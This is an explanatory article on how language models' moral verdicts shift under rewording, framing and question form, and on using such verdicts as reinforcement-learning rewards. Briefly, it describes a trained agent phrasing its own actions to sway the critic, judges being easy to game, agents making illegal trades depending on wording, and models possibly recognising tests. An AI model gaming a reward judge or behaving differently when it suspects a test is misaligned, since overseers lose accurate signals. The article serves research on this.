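# Instability of language models' moral verdicts under rewording and framing, and its effects when the verdicts serve as rewards

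## How does a language model's moral verdict become a reward?

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets it answer questions in ordinary language. Its answer to a moral question, such as whether it is wrong to keep a wallet that somebody left on a bench, is a moral verdict. The verdict can be a label ("wrong"), a choice between options or a score. Many people now ask for such verdicts as advice. Developers also use them as a training signal for other programs, so that those programs learn to avoid whatever the language model labels as wrong.

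Both uses have the same problem. The verdict may change if someone rewords the question, swaps the order of the answers or tells the model to answer as some character, even though the facts about the wallet stay the same. A person who asks for advice gets one answer and can argue with it, but a program in training receives many thousands of verdicts and adjusts to all of them, including the mistaken ones. It therefore matters a good deal how a verdict becomes a number and how training uses that number.

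The training method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that acts in some environment, such as a game) learns from rewards. In the usual setup, described in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), at each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that can be negative (a penalty). The policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards. The agent may itself be a language model, in which case each action is the next token (a word or piece of a word) and the reward usually arrives only at the end of the answer.

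Yang and colleagues sort the sources of reward into three: a model trained on preferences, a fixed rule such as whether a sum comes out right, and a language model that acts as judge. A language model whose verdicts on an agent's actions become reward is a critic. (In textbooks on reinforcement learning the word more often means a network that estimates future reward, which is a different thing.)

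### One action, step by step

Suppose an agent in a simulated town finds an unattended wallet. The designers gave it 1 point for taking the wallet and 0 for leaving it, because its task is to collect money. With nothing else in the reward, the agent learns to take every wallet it finds, so the designers add a critic.

The critic can judge an action only once it is written as a sentence. In a text game it already is, because the player types commands. Elsewhere, somebody has to write a sentence such as "You see a wallet on a bench and keep it," or write a program that produces one. The sentence leaves out most of the situation. If the owner is standing ten metres away and the sentence doesn't mention her, the critic can't take her into account.

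The sentence then goes into a prompt template, the fixed text around the case, which consists of instructions, a question, options and an answer format. Because the template is the same for every action, any quirk in it can affect every verdict.

Next the critic computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token and draws one token at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. The sampling temperature τ sets how random the draw is. In the formula Yang and colleagues give, a token's probability is proportional to exp(logit/τ). If the only possible tokens are "wrong" and "acceptable" and the logit of "wrong" is higher by 1, the critic returns "wrong" about 73% of the time at τ = 1, about 92% at τ = 0.4, and practically always as τ approaches zero. A low temperature makes the critic's answers more consistent but doesn't improve the logits, and a rewording that changes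 the gap from +1 to −1 makes "acceptable" the more likely answer at every temperature.

Finally a few lines of code read the answer, record 1 for "wrong" and 0 for anything else, and work out

r = task reward − λ × (verdict of "wrong")

where λ, the norm weight, sets how much a verdict of "wrong" costs the agent against its task reward. In the town λ is 2. Taking the wallet then earns 1 − 2 = −1 whenever the verdict is "wrong". Leaving it earns 0, on the assumption that the critic never objects to leaving wallets alone, and an agent that maximises reward leaves the wallet. Had the designers set λ at 0.5, taking would still pay 0.5 after a correct verdict, and the agent would go on pocketing wallets under a critic that never erred. At λ = 2 the weak point is the critic itself, since one mistaken "acceptable" turns the −1 into +1.

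### Jiminy Cricket and what followed

Text adventure games are a convenient test bed because every action in them is already text. For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) went through more than 400,000 lines of source code from 25 games by the 1980s publisher Infocom, labeling each morally relevant event and rating its severity from 1 to 3. In expert-written walkthroughs of these games, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral by those labels.

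The team used the labels for measurement. To steer the agent, they used RoBERTa-large, a modest-sized language model that they had trained further on everyday moral judgments. Each input consisted of the word "I", the action and a full stop. The model scored how immoral this sentence was, and the team applied a fixed threshold to the score, "to reduce noise", so that every action was classed as either immoral or not.

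Their main method changed the agent's Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation, and left the reward itself unchanged. The team subtracted 10 from the Q-value of any action above the threshold, which in effect banned the action. They also tried the version that corresponds to the wallet, subtracting 0.5 from the reward whenever the agent did something the model scored as immoral. The average immorality score per episode was 3.13 for the agent with no penalty, 2.15 with the reward penalty and 1.90 with the Q-value penalty, while progress through the games hardly differed. When the games' own labels replaced the language model, the score fell to 1.26 with the reward penalty and 0.13 with the Q-value penalty. Much of the remaining misbehaviour therefore came from errors by the language model, which was only 63.4% accurate on a hard set of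 moral test questions.

Applying a threshold to the score worked better than subtracting 10 times the raw score, which raised immorality to 2.42 and lowered the share of the games completed from 3.64% to 3.08%. With the raw score, a harmless action scored at 0.2 loses 2 points, and meaningless differences between scores affect the agent's choices. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the reward penalty has one advantage over the ban. It comes after the action, when the consequences are visible, and consequences sometimes decide whether an action was wrong.

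In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), Nahian, Frazier and colleagues built three small text worlds in which the task reward conflicts with a reward for socially normal behaviour. In 2023, Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games, and trained agents in it with a thresholded penalty on Q-values that weighted each type of harm separately. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues report in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) that, on ten of the test games, an agent trained this way scored 27.65 points, against 29.67 for an agent trained on game reward alone. Its ethical violations score was 106, against 162 for the reward-only agent, on a scale where an agent that acts at random scores 100.

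Mujtaba and colleagues applied the moral classifier only after training. They left the trained agent unchanged and mixed the classifier's probabilities into its choices when it acted, so it had no chance to adapt to the classifier's mistakes. But the game score fell sharply, to 15.6, when the classifier and agent had equal weight.

Some designs don't use a language model. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026), a hand-written detector monitors a survival game and subtracts 10 for each violation, such as killing a cow when the agent could have grown plants for food. The reward is summed as in the wallet example. Rewording can't affect the detector because it reads the state of the game rather than a sentence about it, but somebody has to write down every violation in advance. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*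 (2026) describes AJAR, a framework that assigns one symbolic judge to each moral value and merges the judges' rewards with the task reward before the agent updates its Q-values.

### A chat model as the source of reward

*Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (Wang, 2024) used GPT-3.5, a general-purpose chat model, instead of a specially trained classifier. The prompt cast the model as "a socially and morally aware person" and asked it to rate an event, such as breaking a vase, from −10 to 10. The agent received the rating directly as reward, with no threshold. It had to cross a small grid, fetch a key and reach a door, which was worth 100. With a vase on the shortest path, an agent trained without the ratings ran into it 215 times in 300 evaluation episodes, while the agent trained with them never did. Fifteen people rated the same five events, and GPT-3.5's ratings fell within their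 range for every event except eating in public, which some people pictured in a restaurant and others on a bus. Because the study used only five events and fixed the consequences by hand, it shows how a model's ratings can serve as reward more than it tests the model's moral judgment.

One of Wang's grids nevertheless shows a problem with adding up verdicts to make a reward. The agent can reach the door by going through a person or through ten vases. GPT-3.5 rated killing a person −10, the lowest score on the scale, and breaking a vase −3, so breaking ten vases totalled −30 and killing the person scored higher. When asked to choose between the two outcomes side by side, the same model chose breaking the vases. The two answers need not contradict each other, because the scale did not allow a score below −10 for killing. To fix the problem, Wang gave a small bonus to whichever route won the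 side-by-side comparison, and late in training the agent no longer went through the person. The comparison also depended on its wording, because GPT-3.5 refused to answer unless the prompt presented the scenario as hypothetical and stated that one of the two outcomes would happen.

### Model judges in 2025 and 2026

The practice has since spread, and language models now also judge medical answers, scientific explanations and translations. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two ways to turn a model's verdicts into rewards. Developers can have the model label which of two answers is better and train a separate reward model on the labels, or they can use its verdicts directly as the policy's rewards, as in the wallet example.

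*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a now-common formula for the direct route. A rubric lists weighted criteria for each question, and the judge marks each criterion True or False. The reward is the sum of the weights marked True divided by the sum of the positive weights. For example, a rubric might have criteria with weights 3, 1 and −2, where the −2 is for something an answer should not contain. An answer marked True on only the criteria weighted 3 and −2 earns (3 − 2)/4 = 0.25. The λ in the wallet example serves the same purpose as the negative weight.

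Zhang and colleagues tested medical and scientific questions, so their results concern model judges in general and not moral verdicts. They trained policies with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to the same question (eight, in their case) and favours those whose reward is above the group's average. If all eight receive the same reward, the policy learns nothing from the group. Ratings from 0 to 10 left fewer ties than True/False verdicts in all eight settings and produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, though they were not consistently more accurate. In the Jiminy Cricket result, by contrast, the coarse verdict worked better. The two results are compatible because a threshold filters out a weak critic's noise but also removes the small differences that a comparison within a group needs.

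The choice of judge also affects the trained model's scores. In *Judging the Judges*, again on medicine and science, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model under five judges, and changing only the judge made its scores vary substantially.

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through 680 ambiguous dilemmas under utilitarian, deontological and virtue ethics and pick an action each time. Those picks became the labels for rewarding a smaller model's decisions in training. Because Claude gave its verdicts before training began, a mistaken one stays in the labels throughout training. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) assume that learned judges are noisy and easy to game. They pair open-ended versions of a task, including moral dilemmas, with versions that a simple rule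 can check, such as multiple-choice questions. They then add a training term that pulls performance on the open-ended versions towards performance on the checkable ones, but not the reverse.

### When a changed verdict counts

The flip rate measures a critic's instability as the share of cases whose verdict differs from a reference verdict after a change to the prompt. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, one of the larger studies of moral verdicts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 personal disputes from Reddit. They ran each original text three times and took the majority verdict as the reference.

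A single flip is weak evidence that rewording changed the verdict, because a critic that samples its answers will sometimes disagree with itself. Retest noise is the share of verdicts that differ when exactly the same prompt runs again. Suppose the critic returns "wrong" for the wallet on 90% of calls. Two calls with the same prompt will then disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. If one call says "wallet" and the other "billfold", and 18% of such pairs still disagree over many repetitions, the synonym had no effect. If the synonym lowered the share of "wrong" answers to 70%, the pairs would disagree 34% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), and only the 16 points above retest noise would be due to the synonym.

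A flip rate can be fairly compared with a noise floor only if both count disagreement in the same way. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's noise floor, which runs from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3, is the share of disputes on which three identical runs failed to agree unanimously. Their flip rate compares one new run with the majority of three, a much easier test to pass. The critic that returns "wrong" on 90% of calls would fail the unanimity test 27% of the time, but a new run of the same prompt would differ from the majority only about 12% of the time. This probably explains why DeepSeek's verdicts flipped on only 8.2% of disputes after trivial edits, which is below its noise floor. A flip rate below this kind of noise floor may therefore still contain a real effect.

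Scherrer and colleagues (2023) had earlier made a similar distinction in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, measuring how uncertain a model's choice is under one fixed question form separately from how uncertain it is when the form varies. The distinction matters for training because retest noise changes from call to call and averages out over repeated calls, but a template's effect does not. If a training run uses one template throughout, any effect of that template on the verdict on wallets is a bias that repeats on every call.

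### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

Even a flip well above retest noise is not always a fault, because a useful critic has to respond to new facts. The verdict may rightly change if the prompt adds that the agent took the wallet to hand it to the police, but it should not change if the prompt only replaces "keep" with "pocket" or lists "acceptable" before "wrong" in the options.

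The boundary between surface edits and changes of substance is harder to draw in real texts than in the wallet example. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva count deleting one sentence as a surface edit, which they treat as textual noise. One such deletion removed the narrator's age, height and weight from a dispute about body image, though a reader might well want to know them. It flipped the verdicts of at least three of the four models. The two researchers put added remarks such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" in a separate group, because a changed verdict could reflect either sensible updating or susceptibility to rhetoric.

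People can reasonably disagree about whether a verdict should depend on who tells the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote first-person posts in the third person and found flips far above their noise floor. They treat the rewriting as preserving the dilemma, and two reviewers who checked 100 altered texts of all types found the core conflict intact in every one. Yet Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that a change of viewpoint can alter how much agency or intention a reader perceives, and that this can be morally relevant. On one view, the same events deserve the same blame, so the flip is a framing effect, a change of verdict caused by presentation while the morally relevant facts stay the same. On another view, a careful judge discounts a first-person account because it comes from an interested party, whereas a third-person account reads like established fact. The narrator is then part of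 the evidence, and at least some of the flips are justified.

When the agent being trained is a language model, it may write the sentence that the critic judges. It could then write either "I kept the wallet" or "I kept the wallet safe", and training adjusts which sentence it writes as well as whether it takes the wallet.

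## How often do verdicts change when a case or its instructions are reworded?

Reported flip rates for moral verdicts range from a few percent to more than half, and in one experiment a paraphrase alone moved an agent's moral choices by 99 percentage points. The figures differ partly because researchers changed different things and counted changes in different ways.

### Eleven versions of the same dispute

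Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give the most detailed breakdown. They took their 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B each had to pick one of five labels: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post gives too little information. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eleven altered versions of every post. The four judges ruled once on each version at a temperature of 0.4, giving about 129,000 verdicts.

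Three of the edits are superficial. Gemini removed a sentence, changed a detail such as the time of day, or added an irrelevant remark, such as one about the weather. Six edits add or replace a single sentence to argue for or against the narrator. In the remaining two, Gemini rewrote the whole post, once in the third person and once in the first person without the forum's jargon. The table gives the flip rates in percent for these edits and for two changes to the instructions.

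| Model | Plain rerun (calculated) | Surface edit | Pleading sentence | Rewritten narration | Explanation before verdict | Instructions in system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3–2.6 | 7.3 | 12.1 | 17.2 | 21 | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1–4.1 | 7.1 | 10.7 | 22.8 | 13 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5–8.9 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 27.0 | 27 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.3–6.5 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 30.2 | 30 | 21 |
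| All four | 2.8–5.5 | 7.5 | 10.8 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely within the models' own noise. But their noise floor requires three runs to agree, while their flip rate only requires one new run to match the majority of three. If a model returns one label with probability p and another with probability q = 1 − p, three runs fail to agree with probability 3pq, and a fourth run departs from the majority of the first three with probability pq(1 + 4pq). The second probability is always between one third and two thirds of the first, and the column for a plain rerun is calculated from this range. GPT-4.1 should flip at most 2.6% of its verdicts on a rerun, against 7.3% after a surface edit. Trivial edits therefore probably change some verdicts for GPT-4.1 and Claude, and perhaps a few for Qwen, while DeepSeek's figure is within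 its noise. The effect is small, and the changes went about equally in both directions.

Rewriting the narration had a much larger effect, flipping 27.3% of verdicts in the third person and 21.3% in the first person. The first-person figure is more surprising because the original posts were already in the first person. That version kept the narrator's voice but dropped the forum's vocabulary, so "AITA" (the forum's abbreviation) in a title became "Am I at fault". The prompt also changed. The models were no longer told that the case came from the forum, and they chose among labels such as "At_Fault" instead of the forum's abbreviations. Most of the flips therefore occurred without a change in point of view, and switching to the third person added only six points. The forum's setting may itself affect verdicts, since its users mostly side with the person who posts, but the experiment can't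 separate that from the effect of the new labels. The rewritten posts drew fewer verdicts against one party and more that blamed everyone or no one.

Sentences pleading for or against the narrator flipped only slightly more verdicts than an irrelevant added sentence, which flipped 8.1%. Sentences against the narrator flipped 11.4%, and sentences in the narrator's favour flipped 10.2%. A statement that everyone the narrator talked to approved flipped 9.1%. The most effective sentence against the narrator, stating that other people thought the narrator was wrong, raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 points. Self-defence backfired, raising that share by 1.9 points.

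In one dispute, a man questions his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea because caffeine has often made her severely anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed no one. When Gemini changed only his closing question, about whether he was wrong, to "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models blamed him. That change hardly seems enough to take him from blameless to solely to blame, even if a man who no longer doubts himself is arguably a little more at fault.

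### Which verdicts flip

The original verdict in the tea dispute was "no one at fault", the least stable kind. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that these verdicts flipped in 54.0% of cases, compared with 50.6% for "everyone at fault", 29.8% for verdicts that blamed the narrator and 8.9% for those that blamed the other party. This ranking is more reliable than the rates themselves, which conflict with other figures in the paper. The models blamed the other party in 55.6% of the original disputes, so the four rates imply an overall flip rate of at least 18%, but the reported average over all eleven edits is 12.4%. The paper also gives a rate of 30.2% for "no one at fault" elsewhere.

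A critic that only has to return "wrong" or "acceptable" would avoid some of these flips. In 42% of flips, the answer to whether the narrator was in the wrong stayed the same, as when a verdict changed from "everyone" to "narrator". The other 58% reversed that answer, which comes to about 7% of all verdicts on altered posts. Models with similar flip rates differed a lot in the share of flips that were reversals, from 28% for GPT-4.1 to 78% for Qwen. Of the reversals, 5,426 went towards blaming the narrator and 3,283 went the other way, so the edits, though varied, increased blame on balance.

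Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested whether a model's own inconsistency predicts its flips. They ran 200 of the original disputes 15 times each and computed the normalized entropy of the answers,

NE = −(1/log 5) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of runs that returned label k and 5 is the number of labels. NE is 0 if every run returns the same label and 1 if the five labels come up equally often. A model that returns one label 12 times and another 3 times scores 0.31. The averages were 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude, 0.093 for Qwen and 0.157 for DeepSeek.

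To avoid using the same run twice, they took the reference verdict from the first run and calculated entropy from the other fourteen. The correlation between entropy and flip rate was then 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and 0.49 for DeepSeek, with the other two models in between (the abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71). In a fitted model, the predicted chance of a flip rose from 15–25% at an entropy of 0.05 to 35–55% at 0.4. Repeating a prompt therefore identifies some of the fragile cases without rewording them. It works worst for GPT-4.1, the most consistent of the four, because that model gives the same verdict across runs on many disputes that a rewording can still flip.

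### Changing the instructions and leaving the case alone

In the standard prompt, the model gave its verdict before explaining it, so the explanation couldn't affect the verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation first, 22.8% of verdicts changed, and the share of verdicts that blamed a single party fell from 71.0% to 67.2%.

In another variant, van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the instructions into the system message, a separate field that developers use for standing instructions, and left only the dispute in the user's message. This changed 22.5% of verdicts and raised the share that blamed a single party to 78.8%. They describe the instructions as identical, but the system version they print has shorter definitions of the labels, and its definition of "no one at fault" omits the remark that nobody needs to be held accountable. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore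 come from the shorter wording rather than the new position.

These figures come from a different sample than the 24.3% for rewritten narration, so they are not directly comparable with it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva drew 1,200 texts with equal numbers of each of GPT-4.1's four blame verdicts, so the kinds of verdict that change most easily are more common than in the full set. The figures for the two instruction changes come from four models' verdicts on the 100 unaltered posts in this sample, so GPT-4.1's 39% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. Across all four prompt formats, verdicts against the other party changed in 40.5% of cases and the other three kinds in about 80%. Weighting these rates by the mix of verdicts in the original posts, instead of equally, is a rough correction that lowers the overall rate by about a fifth. If the same reduction applies to changing the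 order of verdict and explanation, the 22.8% becomes about 19%, still well above the effect of surface edits.

The last variant removed the instructions and gave the model only the post. Another language model then sorted the free-form replies into the five labels, and 55% differed from the standard verdict. Verdicts against the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of replies offered advice without judging anyone. The sorting model agreed with two human raters on only 47.5% and 55.9% of replies, respectively, so the 55% figure may overstate how many verdicts changed. It was much better at identifying whether a reply blamed the narrator, so the drop in blame is probably real.

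Changes to the instructions mostly shifted verdicts in the narrator's favor. Of the flips that reversed whether the narrator was blamed, 1,715 cleared the narrator and 395 blamed them. Without the free-form variant, the counts are 940 and 295. Edits to the posts had, on balance, shifted verdicts against the narrator, so making a critic a little stricter or more lenient can't correct for rewording in general.

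### Models that reason before they answer

Models that write out long reasoning before answering still changed some verdicts when the order of their instructions changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the 1,200 texts to four such models: o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. The overall flip rate was 19.4%, ranging from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B.

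The fairest way to measure the effect of reasoning is to compare models that share a base. Claude gave the same verdict under all three structured prompts in 69.2% of cases with extended thinking and 67.8% without. DeepSeek R1 did so in 61.3% of cases, compared with 58.6% for its base model, DeepSeek V3. The difference between OpenAI's o3-mini (78.4%) and GPT-4.1 (58.9%) was much larger, but those models differ in more than reasoning, so the cause isn't clear.

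Verdicts were less stable on disputes where a model checked its own conclusion or argued the other side in its reasoning. When a model did this under every prompt, its verdicts agreed across prompts only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never did. Harder cases probably prompt more checking, since when one model checked itself on a dispute, the others did so on the same dispute 85.2% of the time. The lower agreement therefore doesn't show that checking makes verdicts worse. All eight models in the study date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and the results could differ for current reasoning models.

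### Agents that act on a paraphrased situation

Using MoralChoice, their 2023 collection of moral dilemmas, Scherrer and colleagues found that language models' answers vary across repeated samples. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of Large Language Models in Moral Judgements* that answers also vary with surface changes to the prompt. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) asked whether the same instability appears when a model acts as an agent, where its verdict is the action it takes rather than a label it gives to someone else's action.

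They wrote three situations, each with a scripted history that ends in one decision:

- An agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak, but its instructions tell it to wait for a legal review before intervening.
- A support agent could recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already declined it.
- An agent for a financial service could answer a customer's question about data policy directly, or send a link as its instructions prefer.

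Libert and colleagues used five full paraphrases of each situation, all of which kept every morally relevant fact and number. They combined each paraphrase with five levels of stakes, such as a leak that stays contained or one that poisons a nearby school. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times on nine models at a temperature of 0.7 and recorded how often the model took the action in question.

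Rates will differ somewhat between paraphrases by chance, because 100 runs of a prompt only estimate its true rate. The stability score S corrects for this. At each level of stakes, they compute the variance of the five rates around their mean p̄, dividing by 4. They subtract p̄(1 − p̄)/100, the variance expected from sampling alone, and set any negative result to 0. They divide the result by 0.30, the largest variance five rates can have, reached when two are 0 and three are 1 or the reverse. Finally, they average over the five levels, take the square root, and subtract it from 1.

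Suppose an agent intervenes in 90%, 80%, 70%, 40% and 20% of runs on the five paraphrases. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.34/4 = 0.085. With 100 runs per paraphrase, sampling accounts for 0.6 × 0.4/100 = 0.0024 of the variance, which leaves 0.0826. Dividing by 0.30 gives 0.275, and the square root is 0.52. If the agent varies this much at all five levels of stakes, S is 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. Another agent intervenes in 55%, 53%, 50%, 47% and 45% of runs. Its variance is 0.0017, less than the 0.0025 expected from sampling, so the ten-point range is treated as noise and S is 1. S can also obscure instability at a single level of stakes. If the first agent varies this much at only one level and is stable at the other four, S is 0.77.

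The figure of 99 percentage points is a simpler statistic, the gap between the highest and lowest rate among five paraphrases at one level of stakes. Libert and colleagues report each model's widest gap across all 15 combinations of situation and level. It was 99 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 97 for GPT-5.4 and 46 for Mistral Large, and above 50 for eight of the nine models. These are worst cases, so they don't show how far a paraphrase usually moves an agent.

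The same models could be highly stable on other cases. Libert and colleagues also compute a combined score, the geometric mean of S and three other measures that can't exceed 1. On the chemical leak, four models had combined scores between 0.98 and 1.00, so their S must be above 0.9. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.21 on the data-policy question. Apart from the changes caused by paraphrasing, the models' verdicts mostly shifted in a consistent direction as the stakes changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan in 96% of runs when it cost little more and in 2% when it would take half the customer's pension.

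### Clinical decisions that hardly moved

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) report very different results in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*. They wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. Two physicians approved every case. The researchers then tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reworded versions.

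Chandak and colleagues used a language model to split each case into a neutral framework and a few phrases that carried the moral content, such as what the patient wanted. They reworded those phrases at five strengths, changing from about 20% to 100% of the words, and left the rest of the case unchanged. They asked for every decision ten times at a temperature of 1.0. Their flip rate is the share of those ten answers that differ from the majority answer to the original text.

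The average flip rate stayed below 9% at every strength of rewording, compared with 3% when the original text was rerun. Reversing the meaning of the phrases, so that a patient who had wanted one treatment now wanted the other, raised it to 23%. A test that pooled all the rewordings found no significant difference from the rerun (p = 0.58), though flips rose very slightly with the strength of the rewording (p = 0.002).

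"No significant difference" slightly overstates the models' stability. The test compares ranks, and on most cases these models gave the same answer every time, with or without rewording. A large change on a few cases would raise the average but barely affect the ranks, so rewording might triple the flip rate, from 3% to almost 9%, without producing a significant result. Even reversing the moral content changed only 23% of answers, so part of the models' stability may come from giving those phrases little weight. Physicians disagreed sharply about the same cases, and in 24 of the 50 neither option won more than 70% of a panel of 25.

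### Why the results differ so much

The difference in counting explains part of the gap. Suppose an agent always acts under four paraphrases and acts 1% of the time under the fifth. The spread is 99 points, but the average flip rate against the majority is about 20%, because only one wording in five changes the decision. If this happens at one of 15 combinations and the other 14 are stable, the overall average is 1.3%. The same model could therefore have a worst-case spread of 99 points and an average flip rate of 9%.

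Neither model generation nor temperature explains much of the difference in stability. GPT-5.2 is among the stable models in the clinical study, but its successor, GPT-5.4, had a spread of 97 points. The clinical study ran at the highest temperature of the three studies and found the fewest flips.

How evenly a model is split between two answers probably explains more, since a small change can flip its answer when the split is nearly even. The entropy results on Reddit disputes also suggest this, as do results from an earlier scenario that Libert and colleagues used in an appendix, in which an agent under pressure can trade illegally on inside information. They tested nine variations of it on seven models. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never made the illegal trade in any version, while the rate for Llama 3.3 ranged from 0% to 88.7% depending on the wording. But Libert and colleagues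 point out that the first three may recognize the scenario as a published test.

Consistency on reruns is only a rough measure of how far a model is from a tie between verdicts, because a low temperature, such as the 0.4 used in the Reddit study, makes the model repeat its verdict even when the logits are fairly close. GPT-4.1 could therefore be almost perfectly consistent on the disputes and still change its verdicts after a modest rewording. Near-perfect consistency at a temperature of 1.0, as in the clinical study, is stronger evidence that the answers are far from a tie.

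Libert and colleagues use their own measure of closeness to a tie, called decisiveness, and six of nine models scored low on it in the data-policy case. They interpret this as the same prompt giving opposite results about half the time. But the measure is calculated from rates averaged over the five paraphrases, so it can't show how much results vary on a single prompt. An agent that always answers directly on three wordings and never on the other two averages 60% and looks undecided, although it never varies on any one wording. Low decisiveness could therefore be a result of paraphrase effects as well as a cause.

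Larger rewrites also tend to change verdicts more. In the insider-trading scenario, Libert and colleagues changed one kind of detail at a time and measured each effect with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Changing the name of the traded stock, the agent, its manager or its tools gave values between 0.11 and 0.16, and changing the company name or the formatting gave 0.20 to 0.25. Rewriting the wording and sentence structure gave more than 0.53. In the Reddit disputes, edits to at most a tenth of the text flipped 7.5% of verdicts, and rewritten narration flipped 24.3%. The clinical team altered one phrase at a time, so even their strongest rewording left most of the case unchanged. But size can't explain every flip, since moving the verdict before or after the explanation changes no word of the dispute and still flips about a fifth of verdicts.

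The remaining possible explanation is that rewording affects models more when they act than when they answer questions. The agents in Libert and colleagues' situations had instructions from an employer, a deadline and a tool that carried out their choice, whereas the Reddit and clinical models only had to judge or advise. Any of these differences could make a paraphrase matter more. But none of the three teams gave the same model the same case both as a question and as a situation in which it could act, so there is no direct evidence for this explanation. If it were true, the large shifts in agents would overstate the instability of a critic used in training, because a critic answers questions about actions and doesn't take them.

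### Translation

Translating a case rewords it completely while ideally preserving its facts. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open-weight models (ones whose files anyone can download) in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They machine-translated two English collections of moral questions and a Chinese one. They also used UniMoral, a collection that includes people's own judgments in each of the six languages. The instructions were in the same language as the case.

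On UniMoral, the models' F1 score, which measures agreement with human labels from 0 to 1, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The models matched English speakers' judgments far better than Hindi speakers', and translation errors can't explain the gap because the cases weren't translated for the test. On the Chinese collection, the models scored highest in Russian, at 0.51, and higher in English than in Chinese. A weaker grasp of some languages could explain much of this variation without any difference in moral outlook.

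The explanations varied less than the verdicts they accompanied. Farid and colleagues had another model label the ethical theories in the reasoning of Qwen-3.5-27B, the best performer. Weighing outcomes was the most common approach in five languages. The exception was Hindi, where reasoning from duties was most common. An expert labelled 20 English and 20 Hindi samples by hand, and the results were close to the labelling model's.

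A model can agree with human labels equally often under two wordings of the same cases and still change many of its verdicts between them. For example, a model might be right on 70% of yes/no cases in English and on 70% of the same cases in Spanish. Its verdicts never change with the language if it is wrong on the same cases in both, but they change 60% of the time if it is wrong on entirely different cases. A developer who only checks a critic's accuracy separately in each language can't distinguish these two possibilities.

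## What do option order, answer labels and yes/no questions do to a verdict?

A critic can change its verdict on an identically worded case when the form of the question changes. "Is it wrong to keep the wallet?" and "Is it acceptable to keep the wallet?" ask for the same judgment, so a critic that answers "yes" to one should answer "no" to the other. Several studies of moral verdicts have found that language models often fail this test, though the studies explain the failures differently.

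### Inaction and the word "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with people on realistic dilemmas, asking the models either to advise someone or to answer as a person would. The preprint, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, describes a first study with 22 dilemmas and a representative US sample of 285 people. The models were more altruistic than the participants when self-interest conflicted with the greater good. In dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, the models usually endorsed doing nothing. Both people and models showed omission bias, a preference for harm through inaction over equal harm through action, but the models showed it more strongly.

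A second study, with 490 participants, again found omission bias and also found a yes–no bias. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so the phrasing of the question affected which action the model endorsed. A model with this bias might answer "no" to both "Should she report her colleague?" and "Should she keep quiet about it?" Cheung and colleagues found no such bias in people. People's choices did shift somewhat with the phrasing. Huang (2026) estimates the average shift in the same data at about 12 percentage points, with no lean towards "no", in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*.

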